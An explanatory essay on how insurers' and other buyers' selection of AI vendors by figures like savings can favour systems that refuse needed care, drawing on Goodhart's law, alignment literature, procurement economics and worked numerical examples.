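# How buyers' choices among AI vendors can favour harmful proxy objectives

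## Background: buying decisions from AI vendors

Organisations often buy the software they use to make decisions about people from outside vendors. Health insurers may use it to judge whether an operation is necessary, employers to sort job applications, lenders to rate borrowers, and public agencies to check claims. When several vendors compete, the easiest way to compare them is by a figure such as money saved, requests denied or cost per hire. One claim is that this comparison can itself cause harm. If the figure that decides a sale improves when a system treats people worse, the harsher system tends to win customers, and this can happen without any developer intending harm.

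Every such purchase involves a buyer, which is the organisation that pays for the decision system, and a vendor, which is the outside company that builds or runs it. It also involves an affected person, such as a patient, applicant or borrower, whom the decision concerns. This person usually has no say in the choice of vendor and may not know that there is one. Users can normally respond to a bad product by no longer paying for it, but the affected person can do this only indirectly. A patient, for example, would have to leave the insurer because of its decision system.

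### What the vendors sell

Much of the AI sold in health insurance is for prior authorization, the rule that payment for a treatment is certain only if the payer approves it before the patient receives it. A vendor's software compares the doctor's request and the medical record with the payer's coverage criteria. It then either approves the request or passes it to a clinician, who may also work for the vendor. Buyers can compare these vendors on savings per member, denial rates and decision time.

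Hiring vendors sell screening systems that rank résumés, or score tests and recorded interviews, and give the recruiter a short list. An employer sees how the people it hired turned out, but it never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. If a screen wrongly drops good applicants, the employer's records contain hardly any evidence of it, while the fall in cost per hire is visible immediately.

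A credit score is a number that ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind on repayments, based mainly on their borrowing records. The lender chooses which score to buy and separately sets the cut-off below which it refuses a loan or charges more. Lenders can check a score against loans that went bad, which is a better test of a vendor's work than savings are, though this check leaves out everyone who never got a loan.

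### How common outside vendors are

In a 2025 survey, 92 percent of health insurers used AI, planned to use it or planned to explore it, and 83 percent worked with third parties to bring it into their operations. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs US public insurance for older people and some disabled people, quoted these figures in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), a call for companies to review treatment requests.

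Both figures go back to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of the chief insurance regulators of the US states. NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* reports that 78 of the 93 insurers that answered already used AI. Of those 78, 43 built their systems in-house around third-party components, 10 developed them jointly with a third party, and 12 had a third party develop them entirely. These 65 insurers make up 83 percent of the AI users, which is easy to misread as a share of all who answered; that share is 70 percent. Eight insurers developed theirs without a third party. "Works with a vendor" can therefore mean buying anything from one component to a whole system, and buying a whole system is less common.

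The 92 percent figure also needs a caveat. According to the regulators' own summary, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), the survey counted generalized linear models, a long-established family of statistical formulas, as AI. The sample also leans towards large companies. An insurer had to answer if it took in more than $250 million in premiums nationwide and did business in one of 16 states, or if it held a significant share of one of those states' markets (NAIC, 2025).

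Of the 76 insurers that sold policies to individuals, 52 used, planned to use or were exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, and only 9 to deny them. One insurer told NAIC that its model either approves a request automatically or sends it to a human for normal review, and cannot deny one. This is only partly reassuring, because such a model still determines which requests are approved at once and which wait for a reviewer, and the threshold between the two can change.

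These answers date from November 2024 to January 2025, and the use of AI has since spread into more consequential work. PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026) describes a shift from using AI to process claims after treatment to using it in decisions about which patients to flag and which treatments to approve in advance. *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it* (Rosanes, 2026) reports the finding in its title from a newer index, which also found that employees at 60 percent of the payers used "shadow" AI tools, meaning tools their employer had not sanctioned. Those insurers' employees were using vendors' products that the insurer had never decided to buy.

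### One purchase, from request to renewal

Private companies seldom publish how they chose a vendor. Medicare's search for reviewers is a useful case because CMS published its requirements, from the first call for applications to the grounds for dismissing a reviewer.

A purchase of this kind starts with a request for proposals, in which the buyer describes the work and invites offers. CMS had identified over 30 companies selling technology for reviewing care or managing medical billing, and it planned to pick one for each of four regions. Patients and doctors would have no choice among them. A patient in Ohio who wanted one of the selected treatments would get the company CMS picked for Ohio. Applicants had to answer nine questions in prose, including questions about their work for other insurers, their clinical staff, how they had trained their AI and how they would manage possible harm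 from automation. The eighth question required a brief estimate of the savings the company expected.

A buying metric is the figure a buyer uses to compare vendors. CMS said it would judge the applications on the completeness and quality of the answers but gave no weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much the savings estimate counted. However, the savings estimate is the answer most easily given as a number, and a committee can rank numbers faster than it can rank essays on clinical ethics.

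In many purchases, the vendor next demonstrates its system by running it on the buyer's past cases or on a small share of current ones. Two trials that CMS cited as grounds for optimism illustrate how much depends on what the buyer measures in the demonstration. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts tried an automated tool on requests for hip and knee procedures and reported that it could process 88 percent of them in real time. In the other trial, researchers compared a model's recommendations on surgery for a narrowed lower spine with those of physicians who reviewed the same cases. The first trial measured speed and the second measured agreement with physicians. A vendor could do very well on the first measure and badly on the second, and neither measures how patients fared.

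The contract then sets what the vendor is paid for. CMS chose to pay vendors a share of the spending they prevent; other buyers may pay a flat fee for each member or each request. The contract also sets what the vendor must report and what stays confidential. The evidence on confidentiality conflicts. Mondaq's *Blue Cross Advocates for Less Regulation of AI by States* reports that the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, which represents a large group of US insurers, wanted to make naming AI vendors to regulators optional, arguing that it might breach agreements with those vendors. But according to Humphreys, 85 percent of the insurers in the commissioners' survey said their contracts put no limits on disclosure to regulators. The association may have had the remaining insurers in mind, or some companies may not have read their contracts with this question in mind.

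Once the system is running, the buyer can usually adjust it. An insurer can require approval for more treatments, and a lender can raise its cut-off for approving loans. The buyer chooses these settings, so the harshness they produce is the buyer's doing, whichever vendor supplied the software.

The last buying decision is whether to renew. CMS divided its six-year pilot into two three-year agreement periods and reserved the right to dismiss a company earlier for poor performance. In the meantime, the companies may have to report how many requests they approved and refused, how long they took, how often doctors resubmitted a request and how often a refusal was reversed on review. At renewal, the buyer can therefore judge a vendor by its record on the buying metric instead of its promises. But the buyer is less free to choose than it was at the start, because the vendor's software now connects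 to the buyer's claims system and perhaps to hospitals' electronic records, and replacing it takes money and months of work. This lock-in protects the incumbent whether it is harsh or lenient.

A purchase can make decisions harsher in several ways. Selection occurs when buyers pick, keep or drop vendors, which changes which systems are in use but not the systems themselves. Adaptation occurs when a vendor alters its own system to win or keep a client. Buyers can also choose harsher settings, without switching vendors or the vendor changing its aims. Suppose an insurer's denials rise in the year after it signs with a new company. The insurer may have chosen a stricter product, the company may have tightened the product to please the insurer, or the insurer may have asked for more requests to go to review. The denial rate alone is not enough to tell which of these happened, and each has a different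 remedy.

### Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

Buyers care about savings partly as a sign of good review, which means paying for what patients need and refusing what they do not. When developers build or tune a system to improve a measurable stand-in like savings instead of the thing that matters, that stand-in is a proxy objective. Developers cannot avoid proxies, because they cannot program a computer to maximise "appropriate care" without first deciding what to count.

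The problem with relying on proxy measures is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who formulated it in the 1970s about monetary policy. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Refusing a useless operation saves money, but so does refusing a useful one, and the accounts record both as savings. As long as nothing depends on the total, a reviewer with high savings may well be good at spotting waste. Once buyers award contracts based on total savings, reviewers who refuse useful operations also rise in the ranking, and buyers can no longer tell from a high total which kind of reviewer they have found.

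A proxy can also be poor from the start, even without any pressure on it. The best-known case in health care was a commercial algorithm, widely used across the United States, that health systems bought to find patients with complex needs and give them extra help. The algorithm predicted what each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. They generally do, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to reach the same score. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. By that estimate, more than a quarter of the places had gone to patients who needed them less.

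The developer afterwards confirmed the finding on its own national data and worked with the researchers on a score that predicted illness along with cost, which removed most of the measured bias. The speed of the fix suggests that nobody had wanted the harm. It could arise without intent because cost was in the billing records and illness was harder to count. The case is good evidence that a product with a harmful proxy can sell widely to buyers who mean well, but the study did not investigate whether those buyers had passed over a fairer rival because it did worse on the figures they used.

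### Misaligned with whom?

Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues goals other than those it ought to have, which raises the question of whose goals it ought to pursue. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on others. It is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of what economists call externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who did not agree to them. Korinek and Balwit's examples include a system that discriminates unfairly when it evaluates applicants for jobs or loans.

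They illustrate the difference with a developer, Mark, whose recommendation system keeps people on a social network but also polarises their politics. In one version, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation, and the system has failed him because he gave it too narrow a goal. In the other, he learns of the polarisation and carries on. The software and the damage are the same, but the system now does what its operator wants, and the failure is social. The same distinction applies to the health algorithm, which was misaligned with a hospital that bought it to find its sickest patients, but not with one that bought it to find its most expensive patients.

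Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and remark in a note that these may be different parties, which makes alignment harder. They normally are different when a system is bought from a vendor, so the scheme needs one more party. The vendor wants the contract and the buyer wants lower costs, and a system can meet both aims at the expense of the person whose request it turns down. Better engineering does not fix that, because the buyer sees nothing wrong with the system.

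Not every refusal is harmful. Korinek and Balwit ask that someone weigh externalities, not that they be eliminated, and they limit social alignment to choices on which a society broadly agrees. Few people would defend an operation that does not help the patient. CMS cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022, and an unnecessary operation can also injure the patient. A vendor that refuses more requests than its rivals may be blocking more unnecessary treatment or turning away people who need care, and its savings look equally good in either case.

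## The argument premise by premise, with a worked calculation

The claim that buyers' choices can favour harmful systems rests on five premises:

1. The systems that vendors offer treat affected persons differently.
2. Buyers choose among vendors largely by a buying metric, such as savings per member.
3. Vendors achieve part of a good figure at the expense of affected persons.
4. Those persons can neither choose the vendor nor leave it.
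5. The winning systems stay in use, or other vendors copy them.

None of these mentions a wish to harm anyone, but each of them is open to challenge.

### Whether vendors differ

The choice of vendor would hardly matter if all vendors sold much the same product. This is quite possible, because vendors of coverage software may build on the same few language models, compare requests with the same insurer's criteria and answer to the same regulators. The buyer can then adjust whichever product it gets.

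*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) examined how far a company can steer an AI system it has adopted. It stress-tested whether systems would reverse a recommendation under pressure from the context, and made them rank the interests of different stakeholders. The vendor's training limited which recommendations a system could produce, and careful local configuration did not remove the limits, so a company can import its vendor's priorities along with the software. The evidence is indirect for commercial systems, because their training is secret. The finding also creates a problem for the argument, because ten vendors that build on one model would import the same priorities and would not differ in that respect. Their differences would have to come from what each adds, such as its thresholds, its training cases and the clinicians who review what the software does not approve.

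Evidence from car emissions testing suggests that such additions matter even when the task is standardised. US states require these tests, and most license private garages to carry them out by a fixed procedure. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier research which found that inspectors who change jobs take on their new employer's pass rate. The strictness of a test therefore depends largely on the firm, even though every firm is supposed to follow the same procedure.

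### Whether buyers choose on a figure

Large insurers and public agencies employ clinicians, lawyers and purchasing specialists, and CMS asked its applicants about much more than savings. A competent buyer knows that the worst supplier may submit the most attractive bid, and economists have worked out how buyers should respond.

In *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, Manelli and Vincent (1995) found that when sellers know the quality of what they offer and the buyer does not, the usual auction, in which the lowest bidder wins, is frequently inefficient. Good quality costs more to supply, so the lowest bidder tends to have the worst product. In the working paper that preceded the article, Manelli and Vincent (1992) concluded that such auctions "typically result in the provision of the lowest quality object".

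A small example in the spirit of their model shows how bad this can get. Suppose the quality q of each seller's product is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The product costs the seller q to supply and is worth 3q to the buyer. The lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid, so each seller does best by bidding its own cost, and the worst product always wins. With two sellers, the buyer on average gets quality of 1/3, worth 1, and pays 2/3, for a gain of 1/3. With nine sellers, the buyer on average gets quality of 1/10, worth 3/10, and pays 1/5, for a gain of 1/10. Each extra bidder reduces the gain further. The buyer would do better by picking a seller at random and offering a flat price of 1, which would bring average quality of 1/2, worth 1.5, and a gain of 1/2. Manelli and Vincent found that in some environments the best method is to make the sellers take-it-or-leave-it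 offers, one seller at a time.

More recently, *Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2025) looked for something between an auction and a lottery for goods, such as custom software, whose quality the buyer learns only long after the purchase. The best auction in that setting may forbid bids within certain ranges. Sellers still compete on price where a lower bid is little indication of quality, but they cannot undercut each other where it is a sign of poor quality. In the simplest version, the buyer refuses any bid below a floor price.

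So a well-advised buyer can avoid choosing on a single figure, but all of these models assume that the buyer suffers when quality is poor. In the example above, the buyer's gain fell from 1/3 to 1/10, which is a good reason to stop holding auctions. An insurer that buys a review system has much less reason to change its method, because it keeps the savings while much of the damage from a bad decision falls on the patient.

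A buyer that does care about quality may also be unable to judge it. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which draws on research into public-sector purchasing of AI, describes purchasers who lack the capacity to evaluate systems and vendors who cite trade secrets to avoid disclosing their algorithms and training data. It reports that even contracts that grant a right to audit often bring no meaningful oversight, because the systems are complex and access to them is restricted. The premise can therefore hold even when savings are not the only criterion. If a buyer gives clinical quality half the marks but cannot tell the vendors apart on it, the other half determines which vendor wins.

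### Where a good figure comes from

A vendor with high savings may be better at finding waste, and a market that rewarded this would be unobjectionable. But there are two economic reasons to expect some of the savings to come from less desirable sources.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines why contracts so seldom reward performance that is easy to measure. For example, a homeowner could promise a builder a bonus for finishing on time, yet such clauses are surprisingly uncommon in home remodelling. In the paper's model, the builder divides attention between something measurable, here punctuality, and something that is not, such as care over details. An hour spent on either takes the same effort. A builder on a fixed wage is content to do a certain amount of work and will divide it as the homeowner asks. But if the contract pays anything for punctuality,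 the builder spends no time on details, because that time could earn more bonus. If a job done without any care is worthless, the best bonus is therefore zero, even for a builder who does not mind risk.

A vendor whose contract depends on savings is in a similar position. Finding grounds for refusal raises the savings figure, while checking whether a refusal was right takes time and can only lower it.

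Holmstrom and Milgrom's mathematics also covers a more favourable case. When only one of two tasks is measurable, the best reward for it depends on the expression

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

Here B₁ and B₂ are what the buyer gains from a little more of the measurable and the unmeasurable task, respectively. C₂₂ is how steeply the cost of the unmeasurable task rises, and C₁₂ is how much harder work on one task makes work on the other. If the tasks compete for effort, C₁₂ is positive and the reward should be low, possibly negative. If work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be higher than it would otherwise be. Reading a medical record thoroughly could have this effect, since it helps a reviewer recognise both useless and necessary operations. Pressure to produce savings might improve the decisions of a vendor that works this way.

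The other reason is that a contract cannot list in advance every way a contractor might lower quality. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a contractor, with prisons as their main case. A contractor can look for ways to cut costs, and some of these, such as hiring cheaper prison guards, can lower quality without breaking the contract.

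Let e be the money a contractor spends on finding economies, c(e) the costs it cuts and b(e) the quality lost as a result. For society, the right amount of cost-cutting is the point at which one more dollar of effort brings one more dollar of savings after subtracting the damage:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1.

The contractor does not bear the loss of quality, so it keeps spending on cost-cutting effort until c′(e) = 1, which is more than is best for society. Suppose c(e) is 20 times the square root of e, and every dollar of effort destroys a dollar's worth of quality. The best choice for society is to spend $25, which cuts costs by $100, destroys $25 of quality and leaves a net gain of $50. The contractor instead spends $100, which cuts costs by $200 and destroys $100 of quality. The contractor gains $100, but the net gain to society is zero.

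In Hart and colleagues' model, a private contractor is the better choice where cost-cutting does little damage. A contractor can negotiate a higher price for improving quality, so its incentive to improve is at least as strong as a public employee's. Costs are always lower under a contractor, but quality may be higher or lower. The model assumes that the government acts for the public and so bears the lost quality. When an insurer signs the contract, patients bear much of the loss, and it affects the insurer only if patients or their employers complain.

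An insurer may also have to pay for more expensive care later if a patient it refused gets sicker. The later bill partly corrects the savings figure, but only if it arrives while the patient is still a member and before the insurer compares vendors again. Refused care counts as savings simply because of how the accounting works, but neither theory can show how much of the difference between AI vendors comes from refused care.

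### Exit and persistence

The people affected have some alternatives. A patient can change insurers at the end of the year, and an applicant can try another employer. If enough of them did so, a harsh system would cost its buyer more in lost customers or staff than it saved.

Hart and colleagues argue that a private supplier has exactly the right incentives if consumers buy the service directly, can judge its quality, and can choose among competing suppliers at every level of quality, because any loss of quality then lowers the price the supplier can charge. They call the ability to judge quality a good assumption for most goods, a plausible one for education and probably the wrong one for health. A patient who wanted to avoid a vendor would have to know that the vendor was behind the refusal of coverage and that another insurer used a better vendor. An applicant seldom learns even that software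 did the initial screening.

They also consider a government that buys on consumers' behalf and can replace a contractor who does a bad job. Buyers of AI can also replace vendors, but a buyer that judges vendors by savings will replace those that save little, so the power to switch adds to the pressure on patients.

The premise that winners last has a different weakness. A vendor may owe its savings to an unusual year and fall back the next. It may also attract lawsuits or lose its contract to a cheaper rival. Lock-in does little to help the argument, since it protects lenient incumbents too. The best reply is that a harsh vendor can do harm without lasting forever. A contract of a few years covers many requests, and losing bidders can use those years to copy whatever won.

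New York's emissions tests are a real market in which to look for these effects. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete by charging less. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in where a driver goes. Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same facility the next year, so strict garages lost customers. The chance of passing also rose by 0.07 percentage points with each additional competing facility within 0.2 miles, or by 0.09 points after adjusting for the neighbourhood and the car's model, age and mileage. Since 7 percent of cars fail, the smaller increase means that about one failure in a hundred became a pass.

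Two further findings suggest that competition was the cause. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, did not become more lenient when more garages were nearby. New garages, which needed customers, were more likely than established ones to respond to competition with leniency. Each additional competitor had only a small effect, however, and the setting differs from AI purchasing. The leniency was illegal and benefited the driver personally, whereas the harm from an AI vendor would usually come from strictness. The parallel is that firms shifted their decisions towards what the paying customer wanted, at the expense of people who were not customers.

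### Three vendors

Three hypothetical vendors, Ash, Birch and Cedar, review the same 1,000 treatment requests. Patients need 800 of the treatments but not the other 200. Each refusal saves $1,000.

| Vendor | Unneeded treatments refused | Needed treatments refused | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 100 | 20 | $120,000 |
| Birch | 120 | 60 | $180,000 |
| Cedar | 110 | 130 | $240,000 |

Birch is the best at finding waste, but Cedar saves the most. Suppose an insurer starts with Ash, and its refusals double within a year, from 120 to 240. If the insurer replaced Ash with Cedar, the cause is selection. If it warned Ash that renewal would depend on savings, and Ash retrained its model until it refused as many requests as Cedar, the cause is adaptation. If it ordered Ash to send far more requests to human reviewers, the cause is buyer settings.

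An investigator could separate these explanations by running stored requests through each version of the software. If Ash's old version produces 240 refusals with the new settings, the insurer's orders explain the rise. If Ash's new version produces 240 with the old settings, Ash's changes explain it. If last year's products from Ash and Cedar already produced 120 and 240 respectively, the insurer's choice of vendor explains it.

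The effects add up across a whole market, and the contribution of each can be calculated. Suppose ten insurers of equal size use these vendors, with five on Ash, three on Birch and two on Cedar. On average they refuse 54 needed treatments per 1,000 requests. Three insurers then move from Ash to Cedar, which raises the average to 87. Ash, with two clients left, retrains its system and refuses 50 needed treatments instead of 20, which raises the average to 93. Two of Birch's clients then order stricter settings, under which Birch refuses 90 needed treatments instead of 60, and the average reaches 99. Of the total rise of 45, selection accounts for 33, Ash's retraining for 6 and the stricter Birch settings for 6. A ban on retraining systems to increase savings would have prevented only 6 of the 45.

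The split depends on the order of events. If Ash had retuned its system before it lost the three clients, adaptation would account for 15 of the rise and selection for 24, although the final average would be the same. Measuring how much selection matters in a real market therefore requires knowing when vendors updated their systems and when buyers changed vendors.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a model of human cooperation. Each person's preferences stay fixed during an interaction, but the mix of people in the population changes because some preferences benefit the people who hold them more than others do. In that model, a technology can increase cooperation at first and still reduce the number of people with cooperative preferences. Similarly, a market of AI vendors can become harsher even though no developer has changed its product.

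### What the buyer knows

The insurer that moved from Ash to Cedar may never have wanted to refuse needed care and may simply have chosen the vendor with the highest savings, but this defence weakens with time. Suppose that in the first year reviewers overturn many of Cedar's refusals, and doctors complain about others. Like Mark in Korinek and Balwit's example, the insurer now knows what its system does, and at renewal it has to decide whether to keep using it.

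It is reasonable to blame a buyer that has good grounds to think a substantial part of the savings comes from cutting needed care, could check this at modest cost, and still renews on savings alone. Even if such a buyer did not intend harm, it was indifferent to it. The test has to include whether the buyer could check, because otherwise a buyer could avoid blame by never asking.

Laboratory experiments suggest that people do use intermediaries in this way. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), participants either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing, though participants who hired agents never had to make the selfish decision themselves.

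Machines can serve the same purpose. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found that people asked for more cheating when they could give a machine a broad goal, or examples to learn from, than when they had to spell out what it should do. "Maximise savings" is one such broad goal. The study's preprint, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that the effect occurred whether people chose to delegate or had to. Delegating to a machine may also do less damage to a person's reputation. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) found that people who delegated a task were blamed less for a bad outcome if an artificial agent had caused it, but not if a human agent had.

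Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), participants preferred artificial agents that benefited their group. But they belonged to that group, so this is weak evidence about how people treat outsiders. *Robbing Peter to pay Paul?* is more relevant because it let an agent raise the principal's profit by taking money from a charity. The principals stood to gain from hiring selfish agents, yet a large proportion set profit targets that an agent could meet without taking the charity's money. Some buyers will therefore probably show restraint once they know who would be harmed by the savings. It is hard to guess how many would from experiments on individuals, since a purchasing committee has a budget to meet and usually sees the patients only as totals.

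### Savings, waste and needed care

The Ash, Birch and Cedar figures were invented so that the vendor with the highest savings would also be the most harmful. A more general calculation gives the average outcome when a buyer picks the vendor with the highest savings from a group of vendors that differ at random.

Let W be the waste a vendor removes and H the needed care it refuses, both in dollars per member per month. The buyer sees only the savings:

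S = W + H.

Suppose that W and H each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across vendors, and that they are independent, so knowing how well a vendor finds waste doesn't help predict how much needed care it refuses. Let the standard deviation, which measures how much vendors vary around the average, be 3 for W and 4 for H. The variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up to 9 + 16 = 25, so the standard deviation of S is 5.

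The first step is to find the winner's average lead over the average vendor. The largest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a tabulated expected value, e(n), which is 1.267 for six draws and 2.043 for thirty. The best of six vendors therefore saves, on average, 5 × 1.267 = $6.34 more than the average vendor.

The remaining step is to divide this lead between W and H. When two independent normal quantities add up to an unusually high total, each on average contributes to the excess in proportion to its variance. H has 16/25 of the variance and so supplies 16/25 of the lead, which is $4.05. As a formula:

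expected rise in the winner's H = (variance of H / standard deviation of S) × e(n).

The same formula with the variance of W gives a rise of $2.28 in waste removed. With thirty vendors, about as many as CMS had identified for its pilot, needed care refused (H) rises by $6.54 and waste removed (W) by $3.68. Selection thus increases both, which is an example of Goodhart's law in a single purchase, without any vendor changing anything. An insurer with 100,000 members that chose the best of six vendors would refuse about $4.9 million more needed care a year than one that picked a vendor at random.

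Having five times as many vendors increases the effect by only about 60 percent. With either number of vendors, 64 cents of every extra dollar saved comes from needed care.

Whether choosing the vendor that saves the most is still worthwhile depends on the value of the refused care. Suppose waste is worth nothing to patients and needed care is worth k times what it costs. The insurer and patients together then do better with that vendor than with one chosen at random only if k is below 1 + 9/16, or about 1.56. The insurer alone gains at any value of k.

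The standard deviations of 3 and 4 are assumptions that make the arithmetic easy, not estimates for real vendors. The calculation also assumes that the savings figures in the bids are accurate. If they contain errors with a standard deviation of 5, as large as the real differences between vendors, the rise in H among six bidders falls from $4.05 to $2.87. The effect also shrinks if the buyer gives weight to other qualities. However, the calculation can understate the effect because the bell curve puts no limit on W, whereas a vendor cannot remove more waste than there is. Once vendors approach that limit, any further savings have to come from needed care. If an audit measured H separately, the buyer would no longer have to choose on S alone.

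### When selection reduces harm

The most important assumption is that W and H are independent. They could be positively correlated if vendors differ mainly in how strict they are, because those that refuse more waste would also refuse more needed care. With a correlation of 0.5 and the original standard deviations, choosing the best of six raises H by $4.58 instead of $4.05.

Vendors could also differ mainly in skill. A system that reads medical records accurately would catch more useless operations and wrongly stop fewer useful ones, much like Holmstrom and Milgrom's case of two tasks that help each other. W and H would then be negatively correlated, and a buyer looking for savings might find the vendor that is gentlest on patients. For correlated quantities, the variance of H in the formula gives way to the covariance of H with S, which is

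variance of H + correlation × (standard deviation of W) × (standard deviation of H).

If the standard deviations are instead 4 for W and 3 for H, with a correlation of −0.8, the covariance of H with S is 9 − 9.6 = −0.6. The variance of S is 16 + 9 − 19.2 = 5.8, so its standard deviation is about 2.41. Choosing the best of six vendors then lowers H by 0.6 / 2.41 × 1.267, or 32 cents, and raises W by $3.37, so patients and the insurer both gain.

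| Standard deviation of W | Standard deviation of H | Correlation | Vendors | Change in waste removed | Change in needed care refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 6 | +2.28 | +4.05 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 30 | +3.68 | +6.54 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 6 | +4.05 | +2.28 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.8 | 6 | +3.37 | −0.32 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.8 | 30 | +5.43 | −0.51 |
| 3 | 4 | −0.8 | 6 | −0.32 | +3.37 |

Selection reduces H only if the correlation between W and H is below minus the standard deviation of H divided by that of W, so a negative correlation alone is not enough. With standard deviations of 4 for W and 3 for H, the limit is −0.75, and a correlation of −0.7 would still leave patients slightly worse off. If H varies more than W, no correlation is negative enough. This is because buyers choose on savings, so a skilled vendor has to save more than its rivals to be picked. Approving a needed operation lowers its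 savings, and it has to more than make up the difference by finding more waste. If all vendors refused the same total amount of care and differed only in accuracy, their savings would be identical, and the buyer could not use them to tell the best vendor from the worst.

In the bottom row, the standard deviations are swapped, and the same correlation of −0.8 has the opposite effect. The buyer ends up with a vendor that refuses more needed care and is slightly worse at finding waste. Savings have the same spread, 2.41, in this market as in the one where patients gain, so even complete data on savings could not show whether choosing on savings helps or harms patients. Finding out requires measuring waste removed and needed care refused separately, for several vendors, on comparable requests.

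## Whether competition serves the buyer or the person affected

The insurer in the last calculation refused more needed care when it chose among thirty vendors than when it chose among six. Competition is usually thought to help customers, because a firm that serves them badly loses them to a rival. A recent theorem makes a similar case that competition among AI vendors can give a user good results even if no vendor shares the user's aims. The theorem is sound, but it applies to the person choosing the vendor, which here is the insurer and not the patient.

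### A theorem in favour of competition

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a user can do nearly as well with several misaligned AI systems as with one perfectly aligned system, provided that the systems are misaligned in different directions. The paper's example is a doctor who consults AI systems about treatments. Each system recommends good treatments but favours the drugs of the company that sponsors it. Because each drug has only one maker, a bias towards one company's drugs is a bias against the others', and the biases cancel out when averaged over all the systems.

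The general condition is that some weighted mix of the vendors' aims comes close to the user's. Let u be the user's utility function, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every outcome, and let U₁, U₂ and so on be the vendors'. There must be weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action the user could take and every state of the world. Mathematicians call the set of all such mixes the convex hull of the vendors' utility functions. The number ε is the largest mismatch that remains after the best mixing.

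In the version of the model that most resembles a purchase, each vendor first fixes how its system will behave. The user then evaluates all the systems and works only with the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues suggest that this describes a user, or her employer, who signs with one provider after a trial period. In every Nash equilibrium, where no vendor could gain by changing only its own system, the user's expected result is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned system would give her.

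To see why in the doctor's case, suppose that half her patients do better on drug A and half on drug B, and that she values the right drug at 0.6 and the wrong one at 0.4. Company A's vendor adds 0.3 to her value if the patient gets drug A and subtracts 0.3 if the patient gets drug B. Company B's vendor has the opposite bias. The two vendors' values average to exactly the doctor's, so ε is zero.

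If both systems always recommend their own company's drug, the doctor gets 0.5 on average from either. If she picks A's, all her patients take drug A, which is worth only 0.2 on average to B's vendor. If B's vendor switched to honest advice, the doctor would choose its system, half the patients would get drug B, and the vendor's average would rise to 0.6. Biased advice from both vendors is therefore unstable, and the doctor ends up with the 0.6 that honest advice gives her.

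The proof generalises this step. If the user were doing much worse than she could, any vendor could win her by offering the perfectly aligned system. In an equilibrium no vendor wants to do this, so each vendor likes the present outcome at least as well as the one the aligned system would produce. The present outcome must then also score at least as well on any weighted mix of the vendors' aims. Since the user's own aims are within ε of one such mix, she loses at most 2ε compared with using the aligned system.

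Collina and colleagues began testing whether real AI systems meet the condition. They treated one language model's scores for 1,000 ethical scenarios as the user's aims. They then had the same model score the scenarios again under a hundred rewordings of its instructions, to represent vendors' imperfect attempts to copy those aims. The best weighted mix of these imitations had a squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single one. For film ratings, where the target was real viewers' average scores, the reduction was between 71 and 75 percent, although a plain average did worse than the best single imitation. They also simulated small markets of up to six vendors, and in most of these a second vendor was enough to improve the user's result significantly.

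The model assumes that the vendors reach an equilibrium that would be hard to compute, and that the user makes the best possible use of whichever system she chooses. She can represent many users only if they all want the same thing.

### The insurer in the user's place

When an insurer buys review software, the insurer is the user in the theorem. It tests the vendors, signs with one and gets the near-optimal result, but the proof does not include the patient. Competition therefore produces what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment, but it produces social alignment only to the extent that the insurer's aims match the patients'.

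Suppose the patient's utility differs from the insurer's by at most δ on every outcome, again allowing for a constant. A short extension of the proof then shows that competition leaves the patient at most 2(ε + δ) below the best achievable result. Since utilities run from 0 to 1, this guarantee holds trivially once ε + δ reaches 1/2. For an expensive treatment that the patient badly needs and the insurer would rather not pay for, δ alone can be close to 1.

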